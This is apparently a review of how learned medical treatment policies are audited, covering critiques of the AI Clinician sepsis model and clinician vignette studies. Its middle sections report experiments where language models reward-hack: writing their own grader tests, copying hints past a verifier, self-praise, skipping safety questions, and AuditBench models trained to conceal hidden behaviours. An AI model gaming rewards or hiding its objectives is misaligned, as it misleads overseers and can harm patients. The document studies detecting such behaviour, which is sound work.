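Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) focused on these problems in the first detailed criticism of the AI Clinician, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that, in the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 versions of the model that the designers had built.

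Jeter and colleagues argued that the evaluation leaves out the hard cases. Some patients die despite good care. Their deaths count against the doctors but barely affect the score of a policy that would have treated them differently, because the evaluation gives those stays almost no weight when scoring that policy.

Weighted importance sampling can overrate a policy that withholds treatment from the sickest patients. Suppose 8 of 80 moderately ill patients die, as do 12 of 20 very ill patients, all of whom the doctors treated. If value is the percentage of patients who survive minus the percentage who die, the doctors' value is 80 − 20 = 60. A policy that copies the doctors for the moderately ill but gives the very ill no treatment matches none of the very ill patients' records, so all 20 get zero weight. Its estimated value comes only from the other 80 patients and is 90 − 10 = 80, which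 is 20 points higher than the doctors'. The AI Clinician's five-observation minimum gave it some protection against this, but over a stay of 14 decisions, a few mismatches are enough to remove most of a patient's weight.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug policy's score rests on the healthiest patients alone, but denied that this was true of their own policy, the AI Clinician. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did. They argued that if the evaluation had favoured withholding treatment, the AI Clinician would mostly have recommended none.

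This is a good answer to the charge that the AI Clinician had learned to do nothing, but a weaker defence of its score. An evaluation that ranks no treatment above actual care can evidently be wrong by more than the difference it is supposed to measure. Other kinds of patient selection could also favour a more aggressive policy.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the system, but without the original code, which became available only in early 2019. They used one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Their version scored well, yet for one patient it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the behavior of a different model, trained on different patients, is not evidence about theirs, and that one trajectory is weak evidence in any case. They also found the example strange because the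 patient's doctors had tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours with little change in the dose, probably for a reason that the records did not show. The designers seem right about this, although such hidden reasons are also a problem for any policy trained on such records.

Another objection was that four-hour blocks are too long for vasopressors, which act almost at once. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start the drug, and the pressure can recover, all within one block. The block's summary may then show normal blood pressure together with a vasopressor, and the policy may learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. The designers conceded that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise given the available data.

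Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy to show that their model fitted the records. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with an actual rate of 22.5%, and the average stay was 14.51 blocks, compared with 14.42. They stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready for clinical use. Neither they nor their critics had looked closely at what the original model predicted for particular patients.

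### Trajectory inspection

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its designers' code and 20,090 intensive-care admissions. Their method compares a real patient's course with *roll-outs*, which are simulations of the course the learned model predicts for that patient under the learned policy.

The team used two rules to choose cases. The first rule selected states where the policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, and where doctors had taken the recommended action at most 1% of the time. Fifteen states met the frequency limit. The second rule selected patients whose predicted outcomes were much better than their real ones, because the team reasoned that a huge improvement was more likely to be a model error than a medical discovery. For each selected patient, the team read the full clinical notes alongside the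 vital signs, the doses and five roll-outs.

The patient they chose for aggressive treatment was a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Her vital signs were stable, and her doctors had nearly or completely stopped both drugs and were giving her diuretics to remove fluid. The most common treatment for patients in her state was no vasopressor and 30 ml of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip open. The policy recommended 848 ml and a moderate dose of vasopressor, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. In two of the five roll-outs, the model then predicted that she would leave intensive care within four hours.

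The other patient had collapsed and was found to have advanced lung cancer. He died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. All five roll-outs predicted that he would survive on restricted fluids and vasopressors, which could not have treated the tumour.

Anyone who reads the notes can see that these predictions are absurd. Ji and colleagues then checked the whole dataset for the faults that the two cases suggested.

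The auditors traced the early discharges to how the designers had prepared the records, which stopped after at most 20 blocks. If a patient was still in intensive care then, the data showed an immediate move to "survived" or "died", based on what happened within 90 days. The model does not track how long a patient has been there, so it spread these artificial endings over the whole stay and predicted that even a critically ill patient might leave at any moment. As a result, the simulated stays were often much too short. The designers' earlier check had missed this because it compared only the average length of stay, which can be right even when the distribution is wrong.

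The aggressive doses came partly from small samples. In the bypass patient's state, only six patients in the training data had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. The algorithm therefore favored the recommended treatment, but if the aggressive dose made no difference, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The rule requiring five observations allowed this recommendation, and the problem was widespread. In the 100 states where doctors had most rarely taken the recommended action, it appeared an average of 6.4 times. Usual practice in 99 of those states was to give no vasopressor, and the policy recommended one in 87. Together, the 100 states made up about a quarter of the training data.

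The roll-outs also contained many patients who went home while still on vasopressors, which doctors would find implausible. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% ended on a vasopressor in the training data, compared with 52.8% in the roll-outs. Ji and colleagues suggest that the four-hour blocks and the artificial endings both contributed, so a faithful copy of the model gives some support to Jeter and colleagues' worry about time blocks.

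Two patients are too small a sample to estimate how often the policy is wrong, and these two were selected because their cases looked suspicious. The advantage of the method is speed, since a random sample might have needed hundreds of cases to find the faults that the team found by starting with two. But the method requires the learned model, the code and the full notes, and a reviewer at the bedside would normally have only the notes on their own patient.

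### The hazard audit

In a 2022 audit, Festor and colleagues, including some of the AI Clinician's designers, counted dangerous recommendations instead of reading cases. They defined four hazards, covering too little and too much of each drug, and looked for them at 984,269 decision points in the same Boston records. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, a rough measure of how full the circulation is.

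| Hazard | Share of decision points where it could arise | How often doctors did it there |
|---|---|---|
| A: low blood pressure, no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 2.9% | 54% |
| B: high blood pressure, maximum vasopressor dose | 12.1% | 2.5% |
| C: low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, no fluid | 0.06% | 54% |
| D: normal blood pressure, clear signs of excess fluid, maximum fluid dose | 1% | 37% |

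The original policy made hazardous recommendations significantly less often than doctors for A, B and D. For C, which could arise at only 661 decision points, the difference was not significant. Across all four, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the policy made 20,079, about 7% fewer.

Retraining with the 30-point penalty, a figure the team found by trial and error, modestly reduced the policy's hazardous recommendations. The retrained policy made 18,929 recommendations that met the experts' definition of a hazard, about 6% fewer than the original policy and 12% fewer than the doctors. It also recommended more low-dose vasopressors, possibly in response to untreated low blood pressure.

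The retrained policy's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues interpret this as a sign that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. These estimates are hard to believe. If the scale still runs from −100 to +100, a score of 99.5 means that almost nobody dies and a score of 0 means that half the patients do, but actual mortality in versions of this dataset was around a fifth. The counts of hazardous recommendations are more trustworthy because they don't require predicting what would have happened to any patient.

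Counts of doctors' mistakes depend on how a mistake is defined. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, mostly in patients with less organ failure, and may have judged that those patients were well enough to tolerate it. Patients with certain brain haemorrhages may receive vasopressors to keep their blood pressure high. Some patients were dying, and not all of them could be removed from the data. A count that treats all these decisions as mistakes makes the doctors look worse than they were, and the learned policy better by comparison.

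In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) found the same gap in the records with another sepsis policy. For patients who later died, the policy recommended vasopressors more and more often as death approached, while doctors' use of them dropped sharply in the last ten hours. The pattern persisted when the team changed the training procedure and the algorithm. The team does not conclude that the doctors were wrong, because families often decide with the doctor to stop extraordinary measures, and the data did not record those decisions. Retraining the policy in several ways would not expose a problem like this, because every version learns from the same records.

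The hazard audit would also have passed the dose recommended for Ji and colleagues' bypass patient. The dose works out at 212 ml of fluid an hour, below the 240 ml threshold for hazard D, and her vasopressor dose was far below the maximum in hazard B. Festor and colleagues say that a fuller list of hazards should include giving fluids to patients with heart failure.

### When agreement goes with survival

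A simpler and more persuasive kind of evidence is that patients did better when their doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Researchers often plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the recommended dose. The curve is typically U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the difference is zero.

Gottesman and colleagues obtained such a U-shaped curve for their learned policy. They found the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so patients who received close to zero dose were mostly not very sick. The learned policy produced nearly the same curve because most of its doses were also close to zero on the scale of the plot.

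The plots in the AI Clinician paper also used each patient's average dose difference, another weakness that Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in their reply. A patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less therefore counted as having received exactly the recommended treatment.

More recent work uses much better statistics. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to add vasopressin for patients already on another vasopressor, norepinephrine. The reward combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and the norepinephrine dose. They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, and their test data included 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

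In those outside hospitals, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The policy also tended to start it earlier and at lower doses of norepinephrine. At least 56% of the patients would therefore have received a drug that their doctors never gave them, so a doctor reviewing the recommendations would have seen an unfamiliar recommendation in most cases.

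Weighted importance sampling favoured the policy. Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared hours in which the doctor's action matched the recommendation with hours in which it didn't, adjusting for how ill the patients were at the time. Agreement was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The team calculated that an unmeasured variable could explain the whole association between agreement and death if it was linked to each by a factor of about 1.46. Links of that strength are plausible in intensive care. For example, the records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and both could affect survival considerably.

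They also ran two checks that should find no effect. The first found no link between agreement and dying in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. This gives some reassurance against errors in the analysis, but the check would probably miss bias from severity of illness, the most worrying kind, because being sicker would not make patients die in odd-numbered hours. The second used a simple rule that started vasopressin two hours after shock began, and found no significant link with mortality.

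The association was less stable when the team changed their own design choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1 (no effect). The result also lost statistical significance with two-hour blocks, and when every part of the reward had equal weight. Some variation is natural because these changes alter the policy or the analysis, but they don't alter what vasopressin does to a patient, so the original result may depend partly on a lucky combination of settings.

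Even if the association is real, it doesn't prove that following the policy would save lives. Kalimouttou and colleagues point out that doctors who start vasopressin early may also watch their patients more closely, and the closer attention could be what helps. They call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside.

An average also doesn't show a reviewer which recommendations to reject. The odds ratio of 0.81 combines hours in which doctor and policy agreed to start vasopressin with hours in which they agreed to wait. Among the 2,362 patients for whom doctors started the drug and the policy also recommended it, the actual and recommended start times fell in the same hour for only 14%. A policy can improve survival overall and still harm a group of patients for whom vasopressin is a bad choice, and the overall odds ratio may not reveal that harm.

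## Training experiments that test audits for reward hacking

Auditors working from hospital records can only estimate how patients would have fared under a learned policy, but researchers who build the training task know the right answer to every case. They can train a model on one reward, score it on the result they actually wanted, and see whether an audit finds the difference. Most of these experiments use computer code or general text. Murphy and Saenz's study of simulated clinical agents comes closest to a bedside decision.

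### Good recommendations from bad procedures

In all three of their tasks, a language model asks for findings before it commits to an action. Each case has a hidden level of risk, and a table gives the value U of every action at every level. The reward is

R = U − 0.03 × n

where n is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 after three questions therefore scores 0.81. Since Murphy and Saenz wrote the table and set the odds of every finding, they could calculate the best possible procedure exactly, including which question to ask next and when to stop.

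They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this method the model makes several attempts at the same case and learns from how each attempt scores compared with the others. These were the results when the reward depended only on the final action and the cost of questions:

| Task | Stage | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
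|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | before RL | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis | after RL | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Medication refills | before RL | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Medication refills | after RL | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Anticoagulant dosing | before RL | −0.022 | 0.396 | 2.8 |
| Anticoagulant dosing | after RL | −0.012 | 0.627 | 1.4 |

Average reward rose in all three tasks while the model asked fewer questions. In the refill task, the model had learned a careful procedure from worked examples before RL began, and RL then reduced its reward on high-risk cases by more than 80%. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the test sets included only two high-risk diagnoses, seven high-risk refills and six patients with a high risk of clots, and the refill and dosing results each come from a single training run.

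The safety of renewing a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller can depend on kidney function, dehydration, side effects and other conditions. A model that asks an average of 1.3 questions can't check all of them. Murphy and Saenz warn that such a system could save time by dropping the kidney check without anyone noticing.

A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation could easily miss this. Suppose 5% of patients who request a refill have failing kidneys, and a policy approves every request without checking kidney function. For the other 95%, approval is correct, and a careful policy would also recommend it. The reviewer can discover the fault only by looking up the kidney function of a patient in the 5%, and a long run of correct approvals gives them less reason to check.

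In the dosing task, the model chose between no anticoagulant, a reduced dose and a full dose. After RL, it asked only one question in 91% of cases and scored much better on patients at high risk of clots. But when Murphy and Saenz read the transcripts, they found that it was treating aggressively on little information. The reward subtracted 0.03 per question. Excluding this penalty, the average value of the model's decisions fell from about 0.06 to 0.03, so the small gain in reward came entirely from asking fewer questions. A reviewer who counted only missed clots would have preferred the new policy. Similarly, counting only missed emergencies would not reveal that a system sends too many patients to emergency care.

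An audit can also miss the decline if it gives the model several tries. Murphy and Saenz sampled 12 attempts per case and recorded whether at least one came close to the best possible result. For high-risk refills, at least one did in every case, both before and after RL, although the typical attempt was much worse after RL. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts would pass this test 98.6% of the time.

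They found these faults by examining how many questions the model asked and in what order. Their audit flagged cases where the model acted after one question, chose emergency treatment without supporting findings, or overused a middle option that does tolerably well on common cases. They suggest showing reviewers which findings the model requested, which ones changed its decision, what information it still lacked, and whether other plausible findings would have changed its action. They have not yet tested this with clinicians.

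Rewarding the model for useful questions helped, but too large a reward made it ask too many. Murphy and Saenz added a bonus of λ times the reduction in uncertainty about the patient's hidden risk. In the dosing task, a useful question reduced uncertainty (measured as entropy) by about 0.33, so λ had to be about 0.1 to offset the 0.03 penalty for asking it. The model asked 1.2 questions per case with λ at 0.03, 2.7 at 0.1, and 4.1 at 0.2, compared with about 3 for the best procedure. At 0.2, the average reward fell to −0.091. Auditors who have the reward changed because a model asks too few questions should therefore check whether the next version asks too many.

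### When reward rises and correctness falls

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulators: road traffic, a Covid outbreak, a video game and insulin dosing. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable, even though the faulty reward rose. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly because the policy switched to a different strategy. One traffic reward, for example, measured average speed instead of travel time. Smaller models let a car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that cars already on the motorway wouldn't have to slow down. Auditors who had approved a smaller model would have had no warning of this behaviour.

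In the insulin task, the proxy measured only the patient's health risk, while the true reward also counted the cost of treatment. An auditor who looked only at glucose levels would presumably have found nothing wrong. In Laidlaw and colleagues' later insulin simulation, the proxy instead gave too much weight to cost, and glucose levels did reveal the problem. So auditors need some idea of what the proxy leaves out before they decide what to measure.

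Pan and colleagues also proposed a test for detectors. The detector is given a trusted policy of moderate quality and must flag other policies that behave abnormally, without too many false alarms. They set up this test for traffic and Covid but not for insulin. In a hospital, the trusted policy would be current practice, so a policy that improved on it would also look abnormal.

Moya and colleagues produced an extreme case with a small language model. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. The model's starting examples were 30% correct answers, 30% wrong but accepted answers, and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts,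 but only 2.2% were correct.

The share of correct answers is the acceptance rate multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the starting examples, this was 60% × 50% = 30%. By the end, the acceptance rate had risen to about 100%, but the share of accepted answers that were correct had fallen to about 2%. The verifier's reward depends only on the acceptance rate.

Training reinforces whatever answers the verifier accepts, and it reinforces the more common kind more often, so hacks can lead to more hacks. In a simpler simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of hacks among accepted answers. At 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, correctness improved for a while and then declined, so an early audit would have found real progress.

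Moya and colleagues' proof implies that the training record alone can't reveal any of this, because the record would look the same if the designers wanted the model to copy the hint. They also prove that even an auditor who knows that hacks exist cannot reliably identify them from this record. No correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers, because the record would look the same if the hacks and the correct answers were swapped.

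A person who reads the prompt doesn't have this problem, because they know the rules and can check the answer. Moya and colleagues added true labels to a random quarter of the accepted answers and used them to train the model away from hacks. Correctness on new prompts reached 95.2%, and labelling every accepted answer raised it only to 97.2%. However, the labels were always right, and the main hack to detect was copying the hint.

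### Dating a shortcut from saved outputs

Another language model is a fairly cheap source of outside information about correctness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can identify when a shortcut began by comparing outputs from early and late checkpoints (saved versions of the model being trained).

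They planted the shortcuts themselves so that they would know when each one began. A judge model scored answers against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, a blessing, or praise of itself. This let them track the score with and without the bonus. They trained a small model with each of the four features on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health conversations (HealthBench). The model learned the shortcut in six of the eight runs. They dated its start to the step where both the bonus and the number of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds.

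On the HealthBench test, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bonus. Training lowered the score to 36.1 for the version that learned to praise itself.

The detector was a language-model agent that received prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early and late outputs, guessed what had changed, counted how often the change appeared, and narrowed down the step where it began. For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran a monitor that judged each response in isolation.

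| Planted shortcut | Actual start (step) | Agent comparing checkpoints | Monitor of single responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health: certain words | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Health: blessings | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Health: self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |
| Instructions: certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions: self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions: format | 301 | 383 | 283 |

All three of the monitor's misses were in the health runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. A single kind wish at the end of a medical answer is harmless, but it becomes suspicious when nearly every answer has one and earlier answers did not. Only someone who compares many outputs will notice this pattern. The agent's largest error was in the format run, where the shortcut grew slowly and its starting date depended heavily on the thresholds.

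This success is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof because the agent started with outside information. As a language model, it had already learned roughly what a good medical answer looks like, and that such an answer doesn't praise itself. It would have less prior knowledge for judging drug doses. If a sepsis policy recommends more vasopressor at step 400 than at step 100, the policy may have found a shortcut or learned something useful.

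All six runs contained a shortcut, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. If a shortcut were already common at the first checkpoint, there would be little change to detect. This could matter in practice because the shortcuts that became common soonest were generally those that good answers already tended to contain.

### Checking where a hack gains most

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how developers can remove a shortcut during training when they have an accurate check but lack the resources to run it on every answer.

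Their method relies on how GRPO works. In its simplest form, each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of the group of answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a cheap verifier gives four answers the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the one that passed is a hack. The average is 0.25, so the hack's advantage is +0.75. An accurate check then exposes the hack, and the developers have to decide what score to give it:

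| Score for the hack | Group average | Hack's advantage | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not caught) | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

A score of 0 treats the hack like any other failure. This removes the incentive to hack in this group, but hacks that nobody checks in other groups still get reinforced. A score of −1 reverses the incentive, making it equally strong against hacking. More generally, if a pass earns a and a failure earns b, a score of 2b − a reverses the incentive. The reversal is exact only when every pass in the group is a hack and all the other answers earned b.

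Checks do the most good in groups where few other answers pass, because a hack gains the most there. If two of the four answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 0.5. With three passes the advantage is 0.25, and with four it is zero. Li and colleagues sort the groups by number of passes and check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest, until the budget runs out.

They tried this on programming problems with a model that had learned to write its own version of the grader's test function. At the start, 24% of its answers were hacks. The accurate check was the real set of tests, which they could run on a third of the passing answers. In three training runs, checking the groups with the fewest passes first brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty, left it at 36–52% in the last ten of 40 steps, compared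 with 53% without any checks. The targeted method also needed about half as many checks as the random one, because the number of passing answers fell as the hacks disappeared.

Targeted checks did no better than random ones when caught hacks scored the same as ordinary failures instead of receiving a negative score. Checking the eight groups with the fewest passes left hacking at 46%, compared with 42% for eight random groups. Even checking every passing answer left hacking at between 1% and 21% in three runs.

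The method also failed when the budget was too small. With a budget of a tenth of passing answers, hacking stayed at 40% and 45% in two runs, while a budget of a fifth brought it below 0.3%. A much heavier penalty at the smaller budget reduced hacking to 2% around steps 16–20. Hacking then rose to 10% by the end and to 45% soon after training resumed, so an auditor who stopped checking at step 20 would have missed the increase.

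Counting wrong answers also understated the problem because, as with the clinical agents, a bad procedure could still produce a correct final answer. Under random checking, 84–95% of answers from late in training contained a home-made test function, and many of these also passed the real tests.

Some schemes check answers at random and enlarge the correction to make up for the ones they miss. In a second task, with arithmetic puzzles, two such schemes also reduced hacking, but the resulting models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained with targeted checks. Targeted checking stayed within about two points of the accuracy achieved by checking every answer, while using 28% of the checks.

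### Reading a reward model's internals

Many language models learn from a *reward model*, a network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a single score, but its internal activity contains more information. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an automatic auditor to use that activity to estimate how likely a high-scoring answer is to be genuine.

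The team trained the auditor against an opponent, a language model that tries to earn high scores from the reward model without being caught. As the opponent found new tricks, the auditor learned to recognise them. The team then froze the auditor and used its estimate A to reduce the reward in ordinary training, usually by multiplying the reward by A². A reward of 0.9 then falls to about 0.71 if A is 0.89, and to about 0.04 if A is 0.21.

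Those two values of A are the averages for 500 genuine answers and 500 hacks, all with high rewards. The reward model scored the two groups almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave average scores of 0.78 and 0.34. In the programming task, a high reward was itself a warning sign, since a sample of the best-scoring answers contained 303 hacks and 2 genuine solutions.

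The auditor's accuracy is uncertain. Beigi and colleagues report that it misclassified between 4% and 9% of high-reward answers, for both genuine answers and hacks, and that it ranked a genuine answer above a hack 82% of the time, averaged over three tasks. Guessing would give 50%. These figures can't describe the same test cases, because error rates that low would put the ranking figure at 85% or more. Even if the auditor misclassified only 7% of each kind, about a fifth of the answers it flagged would be hacks when 2% of all answers are hacks.

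Using the auditor in training reduced cheating on programming tests from 57% to 18% in one model, though the rate before RL was 4%. Flattery fell from 68% to 36%, close to its pre-RL rate of 34%. Auditors were less effective on unfamiliar faults, and those trained on flattery or overlong answers ranked genuine programming answers above hacks only 55–58% of the time, barely better than guessing. An auditor that does well on faults in medical writing might therefore do badly on faults in dosing, and nobody could tell without examples of dosing faults to test it on.

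The method also requires a reward model to examine. The AI Clinician had none, because its reward came directly from patients' survival. Medical language models that learn from a judge's scores are better candidates, provided the developer can inspect the judge's internals.

### Searching for a hidden objective

An outside auditor may have only the finished model, without a training log, reward model or accurate check. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game to test what auditors can do. They trained a language model with a hidden objective and had teams who didn't know the objective search for it. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, Marks and colleagues analysed eight auditing techniques to judge whether such audits are feasible.

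Testing audit techniques on a single model cannot show which ones work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country, and was trained not to confess it. Another language model acted as the auditor, questioning each model and then making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right.

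The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. Letting the target continue plain text or write the user's side of the conversation, two techniques from the 2025 exercise, made no difference when the auditor wrote the prompts itself. When a helper model generated many varied prompts for these techniques, success rose to 58% and 53%. Tools that inspect or alter a model's internal activity did worse than both, and one meant to make the target more honest reduced success to 22%.

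The audits' success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The best technique exposed 83–87% of the models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had stronger training against confessing. RL teaches through practice, without written descriptions, so the lower success rates are probably a better guide to how well audits would expose habits that a model picks up from a faulty reward.

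Sheshadri and colleagues gave every target a hidden behaviour, but a hospital's auditors wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. A list of ten guesses would be of limited use to them without a way to test each one. They could at least question a system that gives advice in words. A policy that outputs only doses can't answer questions, so they would have to see what it recommends for invented patients.

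### From code and text to treatment advice

The correction that Li and colleagues tested needs several separately scored answers to the same case. Researchers can get these from written or simulated patients, but not from hospital records, where each patient received only one course of treatment. Checking the recorded outcomes more accurately wouldn't help a policy like the AI Clinician much either, since the recorded deaths were real. Its worst errors came from small samples, from how its designers had prepared the records, and from sicker patients having received more treatment.

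Language models that give medical advice are closer to the experiments, because developers train them on scored answers. But Murphy and Saenz point out an important difference. In mathematics and programming, a wrong answer or a failing program usually loses reward at once. A model that advises on patients also has to decide what to find out and when to stop, and it can do this badly and still be right about most patients. Murphy and Saenz suggest automatic checks for the parts of the task with definite answers, such as dose calculations, drug interactions and contraindications. Results from programming should apply best to those parts.

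For the rest, a clinician would have to do the accurate check. One of the arithmetic-puzzle runs used a budget of about 1,500 checks over 40 training steps. At five minutes each, that many checks would take a clinician 125 hours, which is expensive but possible.

Clinicians also make mistakes. Suppose they caught 83% of flawed answers and wrongly rejected 29% of sound ones, as doctors did in Festor and colleagues' intensive-care experiment. If each accepted answer scored +1 and each rejected one −1, sound answers would average 0.42 and flawed ones −0.66, so training would still favor sound answers.

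This holds only if the mistakes are random. If clinicians never noticed one kind of flaw, answers with that flaw would always earn +1, compared with 0.42 for sound answers, and training would favour the flawed answers. Li and colleagues expect the same problem with any check with blind spots. It might be especially likely when clinicians do the checking, because RL can teach language models to give wrong answers that people find convincing.

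## Screen-based experiments with sound and flawed recommendations

Vignette experiments are a fairly cheap way to measure whether clinicians notice wrong advice. Researchers describe patients on a screen, add advice to some descriptions, and ask clinicians to decide what to do. Since the researchers choose the advice, they can make it wrong on purpose. Unlike researchers who rely on hospital records, they can also show the same patient to some clinicians with advice and to others without it, so any consistent difference between the decisions comes from the advice and not from the patient.

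A patient in a vignette doesn't get better or worse after the decision, and a mistake harms nobody. The clinician can't examine the patient, ask a nurse or wait an hour. In most of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the advice is flawed, far more than in any system fit for clinical use. According to signal detection theory, reviewers who see flaws that often should be readier to reject advice, so vignettes may overstate how many flaws reviewers would stop in daily work. But the lack of bedside information could make vignettes understate that number, since clinicians sometimes need it to recognize a bad recommendation.

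### Sepsis doses from the AI Clinician

Only one of these experiments used advice from a medical policy trained by RL. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) recruited 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour in 16 cases, the first four for practice. The experiment used 24 patients from the AI Clinician's Boston records. Experts picked half to include cases where the system agreed with past doctors on both drugs, one or neither. The other half were typical sepsis patients.

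Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In the first they saw only the patient's data. In the second they also saw the range of doses that doctors in the records had given to patients in the same state. The third added the AI Clinician's two doses instead, and the fourth added those doses with an explanation. This is how far prescriptions for the same patients differed, on average, from those made with the data alone:

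| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI Clinician's doses with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

Over four hours, 90 ml an hour is about a third of a litre. But the measure counts differences in either direction, so ordinary disagreement between doctors would produce some difference even if the advice had no effect. The 70 ml in the first row is not statistically significant, and the true effect of the AI doses is probably well below 90 ml an hour.

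The explanation made no noticeable difference, which is not surprising because it covered the patient's assigned state and not the choice of dose. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of that state, so a doctor could see why the system had put the patient there. It gave no reason to prefer one dose over another and did not include the number of past patients who had received the recommended dose. For the bypass patient whom Ji and colleagues examined, it would not have shown that the recommended treatment was based on six cases.

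Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and some commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. Their attitude to AI and years of experience also predicted very little. A hospital could not use a questionnaire to find out which doctors the system would sway or whether its explanations worked.

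The experiment can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows the right doses for these patients. The AI Clinician's influence is welcome if its doses are better than the doctors' and dangerous if they are worse.

### Planted errors with known answers

To measure how well people detect bad advice, researchers need cases where they know which advice is bad. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0), and the rating of the drug a clinician chose was their score for that case. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation from an imaginary machine-learning system.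 The recommendation was bad in four of the 12.

Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with good recommendations and 0.299 with bad ones. Only the drop with bad recommendations was statistically significant. Clinicians averaged 0.356 across all 12 cases with advice, so the advice did not help overall. The system alone would have scored 0.667.

The fall of 0.058 is equivalent to only about one clinician in six switching from a choice that would have scored 0.357 to a drug worth 0. The others either ignored the bad recommendation or would have chosen poorly without it. The low scores without advice suggest that the task was hard, or that ordinary psychiatrists and the five specialists, all from the north-eastern United States, disagree about what is best.

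Clinicians' confidence hardly changed, averaging 3.67 on a five-point scale without advice, 3.65 with good advice and 3.62 with bad advice. Reviewers usually escalate a case when they have doubts, so an error that doesn't lower their confidence is unlikely to reach a second expert.

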